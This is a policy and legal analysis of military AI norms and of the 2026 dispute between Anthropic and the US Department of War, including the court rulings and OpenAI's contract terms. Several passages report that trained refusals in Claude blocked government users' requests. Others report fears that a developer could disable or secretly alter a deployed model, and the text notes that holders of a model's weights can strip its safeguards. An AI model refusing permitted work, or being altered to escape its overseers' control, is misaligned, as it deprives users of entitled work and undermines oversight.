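# Military AI Norms and General-Purpose Frontier Models

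## Existing norms for military AI, and what a general-purpose model is

Military AI norms are the directives, declarations and principles governments use to try to regulate how armed forces use artificial intelligence. Most grew out of concern about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack a target on their own. Since 2023, diplomats have also paid growing attention to other military uses, such as intelligence analysis and logistics, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026), a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

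Over the same years, private companies built large language models, which write text, code and plans on request, and armed forces became their customers. The most capable are called frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered US agencies to give national security staff access to such models "without delay". Hospitals, law firms and schools use the same models. Almost nobody had general-purpose models in mind when the norms for military AI took shape.

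### Models, systems and uses

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the network enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The finished weights do not limit the model to one job. The user's written instruction sets the task, so the same model can translate a letter or draft an operations order.

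Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Many frontier developers keep the weights on computers that they or a cloud company control, and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually under a licence. Developers can apply safeguards, which are technical measures that limit what a model does, by training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring traffic for misuse. They can also bind customers to a usage policy, which sets contractual rules on what they may do with the model. However, a customer who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing.

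An agent is a language model with tools and a goal. The model proposes a step, such as a database search, software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats. A person may set the goal and read the outcome without directing the steps in between. The US military's chief digital and AI officer announced in June 2026 that the military is building "an interoperable network of AI agents" for its commanders, according to Bloomberg News in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

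A model is the trained network, a system is the product somebody builds around it with data, tools and an interface, and a use is the task people apply the system to. A hospital might connect a model to its patient files to produce one-page summaries for doctors. An army supply unit could connect the same model to depot stocks and road reports to plan fuel deliveries, and a targeting cell could connect it to drone footage and intercepted messages to rank possible targets. All three systems would share the same weights, but the consequences of a mistake would depend on the use, and could include a stranded convoy in the case of the fuel plan or the death of a family in the case of the target ranking.

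This range of uses is realistic. AI already shortens the time it takes to find and strike a target and helps organise maintenance and supply lines, as AP reported in *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The targeting cell's tool is a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a military decision that a person formally makes. Many of the hard cases involve such software, and the older norms give the least guidance on it.

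### The norms and where they stand

| Norm | Date | Legal force | Object it names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 | 2012, reissued January 2023 | Binding inside the US defence department; not a statute | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems |
| Political Declaration | February 2023, current text November 2023 | None; a political commitment | Military use of AI and autonomy |
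| REAIM summit texts | 2023, 2024, February 2026 | None | AI in the military domain |
| UN talks in Geneva | Expert group since 2017 | No treaty text agreed by the end of 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapon systems |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | 2023, 2024, 2025 | Recommendations | Lethal autonomous weapon systems |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | 2024, 2025 | Recommendations | AI in the military domain |

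The American directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the only one of these with approval procedures and officials who must carry them out. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and prioritise candidates. Designers of both kinds must make sure that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force.

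The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three to approve them again before troops receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming attacks on a base under an operator's supervision. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the directive showed a serious effort at policy and process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of such weapons.

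The White House memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. (The Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025.) A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. The update was still pending on July 24, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. News coverage up to early October shows no sign of a reissued directive, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

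Congress may put part of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording comes from the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite at any time. A statute would keep the requirement in force even if the Pentagon did so.

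The international texts cover more than weapons, but they are not binding. The United States released the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Its signatories, who include the United Kingdom, Japan and Türkiye, accept among other things that "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit the methods, data sources and documentation behind military AI, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026), a student research project for the UN's disarmament research institute.

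The release fell on the last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. The third summit, postponed from September 2025, took place in Spain in February 2026. Of the 85 countries there, 35 signed its "Pathways to Action", according to Grantland and colleagues; the United States and China did not. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson doubts that such agreements change much in practice when the most powerful states openly sideline them. That seems right for the United States and China, but less obviously so for the signatories, some of which buy models from American companies and can set their own conditions.

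A group of governmental experts in Geneva has worked on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty. The group, which decides by consensus, has agreed that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them. Support has also grown for a two-tier scheme that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully and limit the rest.

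During 2025, most states in the group accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but Bruun and colleagues report disagreement over whether the law already requires it. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that humanitarian law does so implicitly, while the United States regards the phrase only as useful guidance. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument on the basis of the chair's draft, while others replied that existing law is sufficient. The group's mandate ends in 2026, and the treaty's review conference in November will decide what, if anything, comes next.

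The UN General Assembly passed two relevant resolutions on December 1, 2025. The one on autonomous weapons urged the Geneva group to finish its work and passed by 164 votes to 6. The United States, which had supported the previous year's text, voted against it. The other resolution deals with military AI in general, so it comes closest to covering language models. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States again voting against, and scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026.

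Secretary-General António Guterres published a report in June 2025 based on submissions about military AI outside autonomous weapons. Thirty-one member states submitted views, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject. Guterres called for a dedicated UN process on military AI. The UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI will not address it, since their mandates cover only non-military uses.

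### What the drafters took for granted

These texts describe machines with defined functions. The ethical principles that the Department of Defense wrote into Directive 3000.09 include a promise that its AI capabilities "will have explicit, well-defined uses". States that answered the Secretary-General's call for views likewise wanted "clear operational boundaries and well-defined use cases". The dispute in Geneva over which functions make a weapon autonomous also presupposes that the weapon has a definite list of functions. India, Japan and Singapore would count a weapon as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets, while Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, think that selection already includes identification.

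Under the directive, testers then use the function as their standard, checking safety and effectiveness "within those defined uses". After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any new "operating state" requires further tests suited to that state, and a change in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system. This scheme is sensible for an interceptor that searches, tracks and fires.

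The rules are also written for an operator whom the armed forces know and have trained. The glossary defines an operator only as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The interface must show operators which actions they perform and which the machine performs, and the armed services must certify their training.

Finally, the state controls development. Under the governability principle, "The DoD will design and engineer AI capabilities to fulfill their intended functions", and the senior review comes early enough for officials to stop a weapon before engineers build it. The audit clause in the Political Declaration also depends on this control, because defence personnel can audit design procedures only if they can see the design. Private contractors have always built most American weapons, but they build them to requirements that the military writes, and the military can reject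 the result.

### Where a general-purpose model departs from them

A general-purpose model has an open-ended function. No document lists everything it can do, and its developer often learns of new abilities after release. An armed force can still define an intended use for the system that contains the model. The White House memorandum takes roughly this approach, directing agencies to adapt commercial AI and ensure that what they choose suits its intended use. This may work for a dedicated targeting tool. Testers can collect past cases where analysts know the right answer and count how often the tool ranks a school above a missile launcher as a target.

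It works less well for a general assistant on a staff officer's desktop. The officer can go from a summary of last night's reports to a comparison of two possible targets in one conversation, with no procurement decision or review in between. Directive 3000.09 offers little help, because an assistant that only advises does not appear to be a weapon system and so would fall outside it. If someone built the assistant into a weapon but the officer still chose the target, the weapon would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

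Analysts disagree about how much of this a better definition could fix. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the directive's test already depends on what a system does, but that people still read it as a test for drones and munitions. It would count any agent as an autonomous weapon system if the agent can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if it exists only as command software. It also says that every agent "whose actions can lead to a kill" would then be in scope. That is broader than the definition supports, because a model that ranks targets for an officer can contribute to a kill but would remain out of scope, since the officer still intervenes. The contributors at Just Security want tighter terms rather than an overhaul, partly because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised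 and "agentic" systems.

A private company trains the model before any military customer writes a requirement, so a senior review "before formal development" comes too late to shape the model. Officials could still refuse the system that a contractor builds on it. The company also chooses the training data and which requests the model refuses. It may treat both as trade secrets, in which case the customer can audit only what the company agrees to disclose. If the company also keeps the weights, it can in practice change the model or cut off access.

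In its memorandum, the White House tries to regain that control by contract. Agencies must ensure that no commercial entity can disable or degrade an AI system on which their people depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government would have little need for such a clause if it already controlled the system's development. But a company that is responsible for a model's behaviour everywhere has reasons to want a say in where it is used, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took its disagreement with the department on this point to court.

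Unlike a missile, a general-purpose language model may have millions of civilian users whose needs its developer must weigh. Its user may be a nurse or a targeting officer. Training the model to refuse to help the public plan attacks can also block a soldier with lawful orders. If the developer loosens that refusal for the soldier, it must either keep a separate version or accept the looser behaviour for everyone.

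Information can leak across the same boundary. Department of War rules on AI-assisted software, in force since September 8, 2026, allow only services that guarantee by contract not to train public or other outside models on government data or prompts, MeriTalk reported in *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Sharing also reverses the usual order of military technology, because the public often gets the better tool first. The White House memorandum requires agencies to revise their purchasing to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

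Developers release new versions of a general-purpose model within months and adjust its safeguards in between. Under Directive 3000.09, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review when its "system algorithms", among other things, "substantially differ" from the approved ones. That threshold is hard to apply to a language model. Retraining can alter every weight while leaving the architecture, the network's basic layout, unchanged, and a small adjustment to the weights can change which requests the model refuses. Reviewers will not be able to keep up if every new version counts as a substantial difference, but if none does, their approval will soon refer to a model that is no longer in use.

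American policy now favours faster change. The White House gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to arrange for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several vendors and to submit standard methods for testing AI. The software rules that MeriTalk described already provide one modest remedy by requiring teams to record which models and versions they use to generate or test code, so that somebody can later trace a fault to its source. Those rules apply to software development and do not cover the model that ranks targets.

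## Anthropic and the US Department of War: can a developer's limits bind a military?

Directive 3000.09 assumes that the state controls how its weapons are developed. When the Pentagon began to use Claude, Anthropic, a private company, held part of that control. In late 2025 the two sides disagreed over how much of it Anthropic could keep. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out two uses, while the Department of War wanted no limits beyond those in law. By the autumn of 2026 two federal courts had ruled on the dispute, one in favor of each side.

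### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out in detail the facts of the dispute that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and then gave it a top secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work.

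Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were only written terms, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

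In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged arguments and draft wording by email from December 4 until March 4.

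On January 9, 2026, while these talks were under way, Secretary Pete Hegseth made the department's demand general policy. In a strategy memorandum, he directed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services, which made the term Michael was negotiating compulsory.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the same subject in a New York Times interview in February. Reporters quoted Hegseth saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

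The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. It was odd to make both threats, because they implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep but also essential.

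Amodei replied in a public statement on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for unrelated work such as answering customers' emails.

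The department prepared the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed designations under two different statutes on March 3, and Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about his latest contract draft, saying they were "very close here". On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

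### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes with different routes of appeal. One was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713). *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under that act can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice. In its petition, Anthropic (2026) called the department's actions a pretext. Its challenge to the designation under the other, older statute (10 U.S.C. 3252) went to Lin in California, together with its challenges to the President's order and Hegseth's announcement.

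On March 26, Lin blocked all the measures before her while the case went on. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to temporarily block the exclusion under section 4713. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. As a result, Anthropic was excluded from defence contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work. The final rulings left this division largely unchanged.

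| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao; Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Measures under review | The President's order, Hegseth's announcement, the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
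| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did it deny due process? | Yes | No |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two definitions. Congress wrote the older one in 2010, when it feared that a globalised technology industry had exposed the military to attacks through its suppliers. It defines the risk as the possibility that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin concluded that these words cover covert acts and hacks, which are quite different from a company announcing which contract terms it will not sign. She found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would turn to sabotage.

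The 2018 definition refers to "any person" instead of the adversary, and its list of acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously", earlier in the list, show that manipulation must also involve a bad motive. Katsas disagreed. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he reasoned that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, and that the statute applies based on what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason. On that reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks.

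The difference in wording is enough to explain how one company can be a supply chain risk under one law and not under the other. But Katsas's reading is very broad. He took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Everybody who builds a product arranges its design, and the leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests. Their protection would then come from the rest of the statute, which also requires the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

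Henderson thought that the majority had stretched the law too far. In her view Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. (The case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the opposite of what she wrote in the passages quoted by MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.)

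### Could Anthropic interfere with an operation?

The two courts also described the danger differently. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered in sworn statements, which the government did not rebut, that once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, or read the prompts. Anthropic said that to change the model it has to train a new one, which the department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

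The government's lawyers then changed their argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still warned of a shut-off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks of model updates, and by the summer the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin treated these shifts as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. She also noted that many defence technology suppliers could in theory hide something in an update, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

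Katsas focused on what happens before delivery. He wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". As evidence, he cited occasions when restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation.

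Anthropic cannot change a model it has delivered, but it decides what the next one will be trained to refuse. Lin's answer is that the department tests every version and chooses when to install it. That is a good answer to the fear of deliberate sabotage, for which there was no evidence, but a weaker one to the possibility that a refusal Anthropic trained in good faith will first appear in a situation nobody thought to test. This could happen with any developer's model, so it is a stronger reason for the department to test more and keep a second supplier than to single out the supplier that was open about its limits.

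### Speech, or a refused contract term?

The courts disagree more sharply about retaliation. A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same without the speech.

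The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found for Anthropic on all of these points. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, and no official had recorded a supply chain concern. Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers had reported the dispute, and the government imposed the punishments a day after Amodei's public statement. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin also noted that later, in April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and that news reports indicated the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

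Katsas found a simpler explanation: the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term that the department considered essential. In its April order, the court had already identified this refusal as the impetus for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

Given the wording of Michael's memorandum, it is hard to believe that the press coverage played no part. Even without that coverage, the department would probably have dropped Anthropic from its own systems, because the January memorandum left no room for a vendor that would not sign the clause. The same cannot be said of a ban that covered every federal agency, or of an order to thousands of private companies to stop trading with Anthropic, since neither was needed to protect a military system. The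 two rulings on speech therefore conflict less than they appear to, because the judges reviewed measures of very different breadth. Some conflict remains, because Lin found that the narrower designation under section 3252 was retaliatory too.

The rulings on due process are harder to reconcile. Lin held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and heard the reply before acting, because nothing was urgent and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. She relied on a decision that the D.C. Circuit itself had issued nine days earlier, about a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". Katsas held that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the exclusion were enough. He treated the procedural shortfalls as harmless, reasoning that hearing Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

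Lin refused to excuse similar errors. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters did not discuss any. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. A careful official with no stake in those negotiations might have asked whether the company could switch Claude off.

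Both rulings can legally stand together. Decisions by courts in California are appealed to the Ninth Circuit, not the D.C. Circuit, and the department needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic's victory therefore protects its business with the rest of the government and with private customers. The company had estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

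### The argument over a private veto

The case against Anthropic's limits starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a defence secretary, but neither voters nor soldiers choose who runs a software company. Elected officials and their appointees should therefore decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. A military that builds a model into its planning also has to know that the model will be available for all of those operations. A supplier that reserves the right to forbid some has what Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), calls "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, the department may insist on "any lawful use" and turn away a supplier that will not agree. AFPI filed the only outside brief supporting the government at the D.C. Circuit.

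Amodei wrote in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The disagreement is over whether Anthropic's limits amount to a "veto". A haulage company that refuses to carry explosives does not control the shipper's business, because the shipper knows this in advance and can hire another company. The department likewise knew both limits before it planned anything, and Hegseth said that he had many other vendors.

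Two episodes make the government's description more plausible than this comparison suggests. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin read this as an offer to relax a limit and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in the chain of decisions. Lin may well be right, but an officer who needed the exception during an attack would still have to wait for the company to answer. A limit without exceptions would be stricter but more predictable.

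The other episode concerns interpretation. "Mass surveillance" has no precise boundary, so someone must decide whether a given operation counts. The disagreement over an overseas operation that troubled Katsas also seems to appear in Lin's account, in which an Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, questioned a use of Claude. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. Still, commanders cannot plan around a term whose meaning they learn only afterwards. Precise definitions in the contract and a quick way to settle doubts before an operation would have addressed much of this concern.

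The government is also right that it depended on Claude. It gave itself six months to remove the model, so it could not easily work around a refusal. That dependence is a good reason to settle the terms before a model goes into military systems, but it does not justify punishing the company elsewhere. Thayer did not claim that it does, and he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

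### The developer's case for refusing

Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it is well placed to know where the model fails, and its argument starts from that knowledge. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the department runs its operations. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that an error would have grave consequences. It also thought that surveillance with Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. A seller with these concerns may decline to sell for those purposes. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

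The claim about reliability is credible, but it describes the models of early 2026 and will go out of date. The department also has information that Anthropic lacks, because it evaluates each version on prompts that imitate real tasks, while Anthropic cannot see how the model performs in operations. An indefinite ban needs a reason beyond reliability, since a later model that passes demanding tests should resolve that objection. A contract could specify the tests.

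Anthropic can answer that tests miss the failures that matter most in war because those failures are rare and strange. The judges who ruled against it nearly said the same at the oral argument in May, when Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They offered this as a reason to let Hegseth exclude Claude, but it is at least as good a reason not to let a language model choose whom to kill. Excluding one developer does not solve the problem, because Claude's replacement will also be a language model.

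The limit on surveillance rests mainly on a different ground, Anthropic's belief that AI makes forms of surveillance possible "that existing law was not written to address". Many lawyers might agree, but a developer has no special authority to say what the law ought to be, and the department can fairly reply that Anthropic should take its complaint to Congress. Anthropic's better answer is that it was withholding its own product and left the government free to act by other means. This answer is less convincing if other developers also refuse. The government loses little when one developer refuses, because it can buy from another, but if every capable developer refused, their shared usage policy would restrict the government much as a law would, without anyone having voted for it.

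The remaining question is what consequences a refusal should have. Everyone in the dispute accepts that the department may stop buying Claude. *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on the legal blog Notice & Comment, remarked that the government did not simply wind down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. An exclusion under section 4713 also applies to subcontractors, so a company that uses Claude to write software for a Pentagon project has to stop. Henderson described the choice a contractor now faces: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

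The department could reply that a supplier that refuses a compulsory term will lose the contract regardless of the statute. That is true of Anthropic's own sales, but losing a contract does not involve an official finding that the company endangers national security or require other companies to drop its product. A smaller developer with fewer civilian customers might well give up its limits to avoid those further consequences.

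### What the courts settled and left open

No court has given a developer the power to impose its limits on an unwilling military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost everything, but Judge Lin stressed that the Department of War is free to choose its AI vendor and may lawfully end its contracts with the company. A developer's limit therefore binds the department only while the department accepts it in a contract. Even then, Anthropic could not detect a breach itself and would probably have to learn of one from an official or a journalist.

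The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and they stopped defending that part of his announcement. This matters to developers with large civilian businesses because it limits how much business they can lose in a dispute with the Pentagon.

The courts could still change whether a trained refusal counts as "manipulation". On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively applies to every government contractor, and that the panel had departed from the circuit's precedents on due process. According to the summary by Varona (2026) in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the decision would put American companies at risk of punishment for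 refusing Pentagon demands. On November 18 the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That claim is difficult to accept because the leading developers all train refusals into their models.

The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was on hold in the Ninth Circuit in late August because both sides had asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Any appeal of her August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If that court agreed with her on retaliation or due process, the two appeals courts would disagree about constitutional questions arising from the same events, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to take the case.

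Neither ruling defines what "lawful" covers. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, but it is unclear whether breaking a directive would make a use unlawful under the clause. If it would not, "any lawful use" permits uses that violate the directive. Even if it would, the Department can loosen the limit by revising the directive.

The courts also did not have to decide whether Hegseth could have carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. He would have had to compel the company to supply Claude on terms it had rejected, and perhaps to train a version without the refusals it thought necessary. Such a power would end a developer's right to decline, a right that both Lin and the government's supporters at AFPI took for granted.

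## The contract terms other developers accepted

While Anthropic held out, its competitors signed, and two of them had already dropped bans of their own. In 2018 Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting, and management chose not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use its AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024. Late that year Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. At the time, Fortune (2024) still described most of the military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests.

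These bans ended when companies rewrote their own policies, which they can do at any time. The wording of a signed contract now matters more than the published principles, because both parties must agree to change it.

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was one of four. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards with the same ceiling to Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for the paperwork and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes, brief officials on coming models, take part in crisis simulations with them and forecast the risks of their own products. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report on the risks of what they sell. The argument over limits came later,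 when the department wanted the models on its classified networks, which Reuters noted carry work such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

### What OpenAI's clauses exclude

OpenAI reached its agreement for those networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), posted the next day, contains the central clauses and lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract's restrictions are narrower than these red lines, and it opens by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes".

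The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department therefore promises nothing about a weapon unless a law, regulation or policy requires human control over it. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no American law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a lawyer could argue that this is not the same as control.

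OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so if these were later loosened, the change would not apply to its models. The published text supports this only in part. One sentence cites Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023, and requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The sentence about human control has no date, and "applicable law" would ordinarily mean the law in force when somebody uses the system. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) quotes the clause with "applicable law" in bold. The White House has ordered a revision of the directive, so it could soon matter which version applies.

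The original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and orders. Critics immediately saw a gap in this wording. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that government agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and that AI analysis of enough of it could in effect become mass surveillance.

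On March 2 OpenAI and the department added a paragraph that addresses this. The system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the department accepts that this covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data. If Jain is right about the law, the amendment forbids something that is currently legal, which makes it the strongest exclusion in the known terms. But "intentionally" and "deliberate" seem to exempt information on Americans that an agency collects while looking for someone else, and Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow that. The paragraph also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might use to argue that it adds nothing to existing law.

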